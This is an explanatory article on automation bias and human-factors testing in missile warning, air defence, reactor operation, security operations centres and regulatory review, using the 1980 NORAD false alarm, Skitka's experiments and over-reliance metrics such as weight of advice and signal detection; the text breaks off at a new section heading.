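# Automation bias and human-factors testing in nuclear-related and cyber operations

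## Automation bias, and the nuclear and cyber work in which it matters

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, more than its accuracy warrants. Much of the early research, in the 1990s, used pilots and simulated cockpits, and later studies covered medicine, process control and military command. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, can do just as much harm. Both errors are a particular concern in missile warning, nuclear plants and the defence of computer networks, where automated systems do most of the monitoring, people make the final decision, and a wrong decision can have severe consequences.

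*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, reconstructs a false alarm that shows the kind of decision at issue. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which processed the data from warning satellites and radars. NORAD's staff had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

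The officers had a processed count of incoming missiles, but also sensor readings that showed none. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that both appeared on the same boards, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. They also noticed that the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce and differed between command posts. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and a Pacific Command airborne command post took off before it ended. A chip had failed in a device that packaged NORAD's results into messages, putting 2s where there should have been zeros.

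That device did not use AI, but the officer would face much the same problem if it were replaced by a model that analyzed the sensor feeds and reported a probable attack. The model's assessment would conflict with the raw data, and the officer would have little time to find out which was wrong.

### The errors and their names

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, divides automation bias into two types of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice despite available evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

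Her first experiment produced many errors of both kinds. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that prompted them when, for example, a gauge entered its red zone. The aid failed to flag 6 events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six occasions the aid also gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so finding automation bias is not by itself a reason to remove an aid.

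Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of people judging used-car prices with AI help, use names for the four outcomes that work equally well elsewhere:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override (as a habit, algorithm aversion) |
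| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (a commission error, if contrary evidence was available) | Corrective override |

The table does not cover the case in which the machine gives no alert, which makes up most of a quiet watch. If nothing is wrong, silence is correct and so is doing nothing, but if something is wrong, the operator either finds it unaided or makes an omission error. Silence is hard to treat as advice because the operator never has to accept or reject it, so nothing prompts a check.

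Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a stricter standard than good average performance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept all of an accurate system's advice will score well just by complying. If the system is right 95 times in 100, they will be too, but they will catch none of its five errors.

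The person's initial judgment also matters. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves "over-reliance" for people who start with the right answer and abandon it for wrong advice. If a security analyst wrongly judges an intrusion harmless and then reads a machine summary that agrees, the machine did not cause the mistake. One bad outcome also does not establish bias. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and the operator cannot check it, it is sensible to follow it every time, even though the operator will occasionally be badly wrong.

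Automation complacency is related to automation bias but distinct from it. It is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Complacency concerns attention, whereas a commission error concerns a choice, but complacency can lead directly to omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that combined research on both, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

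Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is good enough to follow. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat it as distinct from automation bias because someone who does not over-trust a machine does not necessarily distrust it. They also hold that strong automation bias rules out aversion. That seems right for a single piece of advice but less convincing for a whole shift, during which an analyst might dismiss alarms after a run of false ones and still take a screen with no alarms as proof that nothing is happening. Brown was concerned about the first of these errors in 1980, when he told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

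### What "nuclear-adjacent" covers

Work is nuclear-adjacent if an error in it could contribute to a nuclear decision or accident, but the work is not itself the launch or reactor-protection function. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, uses the term for military systems outside formal nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, includes surveillance sensors, conventional weapons, information networks and decision-support systems, which assess a situation or recommend an action but leave the decision to a person. He is particularly concerned that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see; they cannot discount a machine's advice without knowing that a machine produced it.

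Militaries already use such systems heavily. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite reporting that US commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting aid, to get information in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take.

A wider sense of the term is more useful for studying human error. Early warning and threat assessment are part of NC3, but they belong in this wider sense because a warning officer does not launch anything. It also includes air and missile defence, plant control rooms, the review of reactor safety documents, and the cyber defence of networks that serve any of this work. These jobs differ greatly in how much time people have and what they can check.

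A missile warning leaves only minutes to respond. According to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, a US satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile about a minute after launch. Radars then pick up the missile. Because the sensors rely on different physics, a single natural phenomenon is unlikely to fool both. SAC's successor, Strategic Command, has kept this two-sensor method, according to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one can take less. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, subtracts the two to twelve minutes the US launch process takes, leaving at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else, including the president's decision.

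In 1980 the command posts assessed ambiguous data through three levels of conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences at the lowest level and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater list only four that reached the second level in 1979 and 1980, and just one of those began with real missile launches, which were part of a Soviet training exercise. No conference had ever reached the third level, which brings in the president. False indications were therefore routine. A missed attack could destroy the command posts before anyone had used them, and a false alarm that everyone believed could start a nuclear war. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, responds to a request from Congress to study ways of giving the president longer to decide.

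Air and missile defence crews can have even less time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which find, track and shoot at incoming aircraft and missiles. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person orders each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Operators can check a target's speed, course, emissions and reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query, although the query equipment can fail. Missing a real threat lets a missile through, while acting on a false alarm can kill friendly forces or civilians. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after the system had misclassified both aircraft. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people.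 According to the same study, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

Operators in a nuclear plant control room have minutes to hours to make decisions. Protection systems shut the reactor down automatically when it crosses set limits, so operators don't have to make the fastest decisions. They do have to work out what has failed, which procedure applies, and whether to shut down early. Besides alarms and computer displays, they have separate instruments and can send a colleague to look at a pump. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts power generation and costs money, while a missed fault can damage the reactor and, at worst, release radioactivity.

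Skitka tested a simple version of this on 61 students. They read a scenario in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating, and chose which to believe under various stated reliabilities. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.04, so there was no overall preference, but individual scores were spread evenly across the whole range. Students also leaned towards whichever source recommended shutting down. Because these were students reading a written scenario, the result is little guide to how a trained crew would behave. It does suggest that people are less prone to automation bias when the contrary evidence is already in front of them, as it was for the officers in June 1980, than when they have to look for it.

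A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and investigates security alerts, receives more alerts than it can investigate fully. Detection software puts them in a queue, each with a severity score and, increasingly, an AI-written summary and suggested verdict. An analyst may face hundreds in a shift, and 300 in eight hours leaves 96 seconds for each. The analyst can open the raw logs or contact the user of a suspect machine for some alerts, but not for all of them. Wrongly dismissing an alert can leave an intruder in the network for months, while acting on a false alarm wastes time or takes a working server offline. An intruder may also have altered the logs that the analyst would use to check the software.

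Safety review is slow. Staff at a regulator read a reactor developer's technical submissions over months, and a licensing proceeding can last years. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) considers AI tools that summarise these documents, check them against requirements and flag anomalies, a use that is still limited. Reviewers have the underlying record, so they can in principle check everything, and several layers of staff and management look at the result. But the record is enormous, and each layer may assume that another has checked the AI's output. A false finding causes delay, while a missed flaw can end up in a licensed plant, where there may be no alarm to reveal it before something breaks.

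### When a human in the loop is a safeguard

Laws and military policies often address machine error by keeping a human in the loop, which means a person must approve an action before the system takes it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for such oversight to be effective. The person needs causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose that action), self-control (the ability to stay attentive and carry the action out) and fitting intentions (wanting to avert the harm).

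In June 1980, these conditions were only partly met. SAC's officers could see the sensor readings, but NORAD, whose equipment was generating the error, had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC's standing instruction was to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so an officer who doubted the display had little discretion. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked, but they were less sure that the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

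A second source is also a useful check only if it is independent of the first. Mishra and colleagues showed some of their 240 participants two separate AI assessments of a car's price, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. Seeing the two agree made participants more likely to follow the AI's overall advice, although that advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Two warning displays that draw on the same faulty processor would likewise reassure operators by agreeing, without making the warning any more likely to be correct.

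*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that error detection depends on detectable errors, a person able to detect them, and an intervention that works. It warns that where these are missing, oversight creates an illusion of control and leaves people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The Patriot missile system came close to this in 2003. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved engaging a wrongly identified target.

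Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that human control can make things worse. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Human review of a system's advice can also add errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An operator who catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 30 good ones leaves 55 errors instead of 50. That could still be a good trade in missile warning, where believing one false attack may do more harm than any number of needless checks. It could be a very bad trade in a SOC, where the 30 rejected recommendations might include the one real intrusion of the month.

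## Why trained operators stop checking the machine

Experts make fewer automation-bias errors than novices, but still make them. The early evidence came from aircraft cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), had pilots fly scenarios in "glass cockpits", where computer displays replace most of the dials, and included events that gave them a chance to make omission or commission errors. According to Stein, pilots in this line of research followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both the other evidence and their own earlier assessment. Some shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not.

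Mosier and colleagues describe automation bias as using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. Such shortcuts are often sensible, because a pilot who verified every reading would have no time to fly, and a security analyst who reopened every alert would get through only a fraction of the queue. So before calling an unchecked error a bias, it helps to work out whether a check would have been worth making.

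### When a check is worth its cost

On average, checking a piece of advice pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. That cost includes any harm from wrongly rejecting good advice.

Suppose a security analyst's software marks an alert as harmless. In this example, which uses invented figures, a check costs $20 of the analyst's time and finds half of the software's errors, and a missed intrusion usually costs $2,000 to clean up.

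| Situation | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre software | 5% | 50% | $2,000 | $50 | $20 | Yes |
| Better software | 1% | 50% | $2,000 | $10 | $20 | No |
| Better software, rare catastrophe possible | 1% | 50% | $52,000 | $260 | $20 | Yes |
| The same, with a superficial check | 1% | 2% | $52,000 | $10 | $20 | No |

If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, checking no longer pays for itself. The analyst would spend $4,000 on 200 checks to find one error worth $2,000.

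A rare catastrophe reverses this. If one missed intrusion in 1,000 reaches something critical and costs $50 million, the average loss per error rises to about $52,000, and checking pays for itself 13 times over. But the analyst will hardly ever see an error that bad. It comes up once in 100,000 alerts, which at 300 alerts a shift is about once in 333 shifts, or roughly a year and a half of work. On nearly all the other days, checking will look pointless. The analyst also has to spend time on the checks and deal with a growing queue, while the organisation bears most of the loss from an error.

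A check that cannot find an error is not worth making, however large the potential loss. If an intruder has altered the logs, or the analyst only rereads the software's summary, the chance that a check catches an error (d) falls towards zero, and the value of checking falls with it.

Whether an operator checks too little therefore depends on the stakes and the software's known error rate. An analyst who trusts the better software when only $2,000 is at risk is behaving sensibly, even when it misses something. The same behaviour is a mistake where a catastrophe is possible, although whoever allowed 96 seconds for each alert may be responsible for it.

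The effort of checking is a weaker excuse for the students in Skitka's first experiment. The gauges, which they knew to be reliable, were on the same screen as the aid, so a check took only a glance. They also underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 81% or 82% when it was 94%. They had little to lose because they were taking part for course credit, so a low L could explain some of their carelessness. That explanation is less convincing for the pilots, who had professional reasons to handle an engine fire correctly.

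### What wears checking down

The first cause is trust learned from repeated success. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and became absorbed in emails and calls. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote. Weeks later, a driver using Autopilot died when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system then trusted other systems that might be less capable.

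Stein calls the professional version of this "learned carelessness": a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that aids with consistent accuracy led to more errors than aids whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that users of an aid with periods of low accuracy get regular practice at catching its mistakes. The table of correlations for Skitka's first experiment shows that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, although her text describes the opposite relationship.

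A run of correct verdicts is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. After 300 in a row, an analyst can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. In the catastrophe example, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 1 in 1,300, and the analyst would need about 3,900 correct verdicts in a row to be 95% confident that it is that low. The analyst would also have to verify each one, because an unchecked wrong verdict looks the same as a right one until the damage appears.

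An operator who trusts a machine has good reason to turn to other work. The 2010 review of complacency and bias found that complacency arises mainly in this way, but heavy workload does not fully explain it. Skitka's aided students tracked their moving target no better than the unaided ones and found the session just as difficult, so any attention they took off the gauges did not noticeably help them elsewhere. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found both omission and commission errors, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed the number of errors people made. This gives reason to doubt that a lighter workload alone would restore checking.

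The effort of checking probably matters more. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one aircraft engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students saw both reports side by side, with a stated reliability for each. On average they favoured neither source, and when one was more reliable, they mostly went with it. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the contrary evidence, not because they see it and discount it.

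In real work, the contrary evidence is rarely laid out like that. An analyst has to open the logs or call a user to find it, and a reactor safety reviewer may have to find one assumption in a submission too large for anyone to absorb in full. In Stein's account of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the crews were well trained, but checking a target independently was mentally demanding and their training had not emphasized it enough.

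Time pressure makes checking harder to justify. With 18 minutes left to decide on a missile warning, a five-minute check uses more than a quarter of the time. In experiments that Stein cites, time pressure had little effect on choices between possible gains, but when losses were possible it made people more sensitive to how the experimenters framed the options. A warning officer has to weigh possible losses, and an automated assessment frames the options.

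Stein argues that even reviewers with months to work can get used to a reliable tool, treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, and lose the skills they would need to catch the tool's errors. In the model, these reviewers have time to check, but d has fallen.

People also anchor on the first answer they see. Stein describes a narrowing of hypotheses, in which users search less widely for other explanations once a system has framed the likely problem. They then check the system's answer by looking for evidence that supports it, which is less likely to expose an error.

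Medical experiments give some idea of the size of the effect. Stein reports that junior doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers deliberately made the software's readings wrong. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Forming an opinion first helps, but across several studies, clinicians who had already reached the right answer still switched to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

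These results are evidence against Skitka's conclusion that people merely fail to look. The clinicians in the 13-state study had the contrary evidence in front of them and were not under ordinary clinical time pressure, yet they deferred to the AI. Making evidence easy to see removes one cause of commission errors, but someone who has already accepted an answer may still explain the evidence away.

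Finally, operators share responsibility with other people and with machines. Suppose a check costs $20 and is worth $50 to a reviewer working alone. If a colleague will catch 80% of the errors anyway, the same check is worth only $10, so the reviewer skips it. If the colleague reasons the same way, nobody checks.

Skitka tested whether a second person helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. This suggests that adding someone with other duties is not enough, though it doesn't rule out a benefit from a dedicated checker.

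People can also hand responsibility to the machine. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. These correlations don't show whether the feeling or the errors came first, but other experiments have found that people who feel personally accountable make fewer errors of both kinds.

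### The lumberjack effect

Most of these causes should grow stronger as a machine takes over more of the work. Human-factors researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the sensing, deciding and acting a machine does. A security tool might pick out suspicious log entries, conclude that someone has stolen a password, recommend disconnecting a server, or disconnect the server itself. Each step is a higher degree of automation than the one before. The degree also rises when a person loses the power to veto an action.

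The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is a predicted trade-off in using more automation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) predicts that a higher degree of automation (the "DOA" of the title) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works. When it fails, people who had more automation should do worse than those who had less, partly because they have lost situation awareness, which is knowing the current state of the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

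The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which some of the same researchers combined 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranking with people's performance and situation awareness. More automation was associated with better routine performance (average correlation 0.51), but also with worse performance after the automation had failed (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). The evidence for lower workload was weaker. Worse performance after failures and lower situation awareness seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

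This is reasonable support for the prediction, but it has gaps. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex working settings. They also dispute whether a later study of reactor crews, which found no such trade-off, properly tested the effect. A more important limitation for automation bias is that the meta-analysis measured failure performance by having people take a task back after the automation had broken down completely. People in that position know the automation has failed, whereas an officer reading a confident but mistaken threat assessment does not know it is wrong, so the correlation of −0.34 is only indirect evidence about wrong advice.

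The right amount of automation, like the value of a check, depends on how often the system fails and how serious each failure is. A designer can't work it out from the correlations either.

### What language models add

Older aids mostly gave a reading, an alarm or a short instruction. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can summarise the evidence, give a verdict and argue for it in fluent prose. The argument makes an error look less likely, even when it isn't. In the 13-state study, explanations did little to help clinicians spot bad advice. Clinicians given biased AI with explanations were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate than they were without AI, and the difference from biased AI without explanations was not statistically significant.

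Recent experiments have found similar deference to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Patel reports in a healthcare technology newsletter that the accuracy of physicians with AI training fell by 14 to 18 percentage points after they saw erroneous advice. A newsletter is a weak source for the exact number, but the size is plausible given the 11.3 points in the 13-state study.

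Good advice from a language model can help just as much, but users have difficulty telling it from bad advice. In a randomised trial of chest-pain assessment that Stein cites, help from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

That is harder when a model presents every verdict with the same confidence. The better security software in the earlier example is wrong about 1% of the time, with $2,000 at stake. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts are difficult, and that the software gets 8% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the rest. If it marked the difficult ones, the analyst could check just those 10, spending $200 to avoid an average loss of $800. If it presents all 100 verdicts with equal confidence, the analyst knows only the average error rate. At 1% checking doesn't pay, so the sensible choice is to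 check nothing, even though checking the difficult ones would have been worthwhile.

People who lack a good signal of when to doubt a machine may rely on a poor one. In the used-car study, for example, participants took agreement between two AI assessments as reassurance.

Summaries also make checking more work. In June 1980, SAC's officers could check the missile count on their display by calling NORAD, whose staff could see that the sensors had detected no launch. If NORAD's staff had had only a model's one-paragraph summary, they would have had to call up the original feeds, work out which ones mattered and interpret them before the deadline. A summary also doesn't show what it has left out. If it omits an odd reading that the reader would have noticed in the original data, the reader may commit an omission error without having ignored anything they were shown.

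AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively or consistently. The problem can spread through an organisation when one person's summary becomes the next person's evidence. Stein warns that a safety review whose written record reproduces the AI's reasoning would still look like a review but would be less effective as one. A manager would see a complete argument and a human signature in the record, but no independent assessment of the reactor design.

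A model-written summary complicates the distinction in the lumberjack research between analysing information and selecting an action. It counts as analysis, where the experiments found fewer problems, because the reader still makes the decision. But if the reader sees only the summary, and it supports only one course of action, the summary has largely determined the decision.

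## How over-reliance is measured

To find out whether a machine's advice changed someone's decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They usually ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used this method and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). The second method is closer to how a warning officer or a security analyst works, but it doesn't record what the person would have decided alone, so researchers have to compare people who saw the advice with others who did not.

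### Error rates and their denominators

Suppose a security analyst judges 200 alerts as malicious or harmless, sees the software's verdict on each, and then gives a final answer. The software is wrong about 10 of the alerts, and the analyst always keeps an initial answer that matches the software's verdict.

| Before the analyst sees the advice | Alerts | Analyst switches | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
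| Analyst right, software right | 158 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst wrong, software wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyst wrong, software right | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Analyst right, software wrong | 8 | 4 | 4 |

These counts give three common measures:

- Error rate given wrong advice = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%
- Rejection rate given right advice = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 8 ÷ 190 = 4%
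- Switching rate = changes to the machine's answer ÷ initial disagreements = 28 ÷ 40 = 70%

The share of wrong advice the analyst followed, 60%, is the relevant figure for judging whether the analyst is an effective check on the software. Dividing the six errors by all 200 alerts gives 3%, which makes them look much less serious. That figure is useful for predicting how many errors a shift will produce, but it depends heavily on how often the software fails. If the software had been wrong about 100 alerts and the analyst had still followed 60% of the wrong advice, it would have been 30%, with no change in the analyst's behaviour.

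Researchers also use other denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines over-reliance as right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides only by the initial disagreements in which the AI was wrong, which gives 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. The same analyst's over-reliance could therefore be reported as 3%, 10%, 50% or 60%, and percentages from different studies are not comparable unless the denominators match. The 50% figure leaves out the two alerts the analyst had already misjudged, so it is the best guide to whether the software changed the analyst's mind.

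A study should also measure under-reliance, which is the failure to follow correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of skin-lesion images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). The net gain was 57 correct answers out of 5,352, consistent with the study's reported improvement of about 1%. Measuring only over-reliance would have missed the main problem, which was that the dermatologists did not follow most of the advice that could have corrected their errors.

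The analyst in the example made 14 errors with the software's help, far fewer than the 34 the analyst would have made alone but more than the software's 10. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that many studies have found people with AI advice doing worse than the AI alone. They split the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

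A perfect judge would have switched to the software's answer on all 32 alerts where only the software was right, and on no others. The analyst switched 28 times, which is four too few. If all 28 switches had been correct, the 40 disagreements would have led to 4 errors instead of 12. So 4 of the errors are due to switching too rarely, and the other 8 are due to switching on the wrong alerts.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The researchers measured this loss against an ideal person who extracts everything useful from the available information, so no real person could have avoided all of it. Still, the result suggests that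 participants needed a way to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and that a general warning to trust it less would not have helped them much.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* uses "compliance" for the share of an aid's alarms that the screener confirms, and "reliance" for the share of bags without an alarm that the screener passes. Neither figure accounts for whether the aid was right. A screener who passes 99% of the bags that the aid passed may be careless or careful, because nearly all of those bags are harmless. To measure omission errors, researchers have to look only at bags that contained a threat the aid missed.

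### Weight of advice

Some judgments are estimates, such as the probability that a missile warning is real. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If an officer's first estimate is 10%, a model's is 90%, and the officer moves to 34%, the weight is 24 ÷ 80, or 0.3. (An appendix to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* prints this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped.) A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and hard to interpret when the final estimate falls outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* dropped both kinds of trial.

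Studies typically report that people give advice a mean weight of about 0.3, according to Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. They point out that someone could reach that mean by ignoring the advice 70% of the time and adopting it completely the other 30%. The difference would matter in a warning centre. If two officers each put the chance of an attack at 10% and the system put it at 90%, one officer might always report 34%, while the other reported 90% for three warnings in ten and 10% for the rest. An earlier study they cite found peaks at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, so researchers should report the whole distribution as well as the mean.

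Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of two colours in a display, with advice from a machine. The most common strategy was to move a fixed fraction of the way towards the advice, however far away it was. A warning officer who used this strategy would change their estimate most when the machine's was furthest from their own, even if the machine was badly wrong. But this was a simple visual task with feedback after every trial, so it is weak evidence about warning officers.

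The weight of advice also does not show whether the person was right to change their estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) covered 129 datasets and 17,296 people. It found that people moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested high quality, and 32% of the way towards advisers who seemed to be of low quality. Either could be too much or too little, depending on how good the advice was.

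### Signal detection

Error rates mix up two things: how well a person can tell a real problem from a harmless event, and how much evidence they want before they act. Signal detection theory separates them. It starts from the hit rate H (the share of real problems the person reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless events the person reports as problems):

sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

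criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell real problems from harmless events, and a higher d' means they can tell them apart more reliably. A positive c means the person leans towards reporting nothing, and a negative c towards raising an alarm.

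Take an invented analyst who works first without AI, and then on events for which an AI has given no alert.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| AI silent | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The analyst now misses 50 of every 100 real intrusions instead of 20. The analyst's d' has barely changed, which means the analyst still tells real intrusions from harmless activity about as well as before. The misses rose because the analyst now demands more evidence before reporting anything. More training in what intrusions look like would therefore do little to reduce the extra misses.

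It does not follow that the higher threshold is a mistake. If the AI is any good, an event it has not flagged is less likely to be an intrusion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best strategy with an aid is to use two thresholds, a lower one after an alert and a higher one after silence. How much higher depends on how rare the problem is and what each error costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula, which simplifies here to:

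β* = (probability harmless ÷ probability real) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The best criterion is then ln(β*) ÷ d'. Suppose a miss costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $20. If one in 100 unflagged events is a real intrusion, β* is 0.99 and the best criterion is about 0. The analyst should have kept the old threshold, so the shift to 0.82 is automation bias. If only one in 400 is real, β* is 3.99 and the best criterion is about 0.84, so the same shift is almost exactly right. A researcher needs to know the base rate and the costs to tell whether the shift is automation bias.

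In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d'). But all three groups that received recommendations had lower criteria than the people without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34, so they needed less evidence to accept a theme. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

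Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". They show that an accuracy score can miss a change in how people decide, but it is less clear whether the change was harmful. Participants were cautious to begin with, so a lower threshold may have brought them closer to the best one. They were also members of the public solving word puzzles, so the finding about knowledge may not apply to professionals.

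Researchers can use the same method with the machine's errors as the signal, so that a hit is a machine error the person catches and a false alarm is a correct output the person changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. But as Gaube and colleagues note, useful cues may not reach the person in time. Lower d' could therefore come from a poor display, and telling the operator to be more suspicious would not fix that.

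The calculation can fail when there are few errors to catch. An analyst who catches all four errors has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A standard correction adds half a hit and one trial, which gives a usable but imprecise rate of 4.5 ÷ 5, or 0.90.

### How people check

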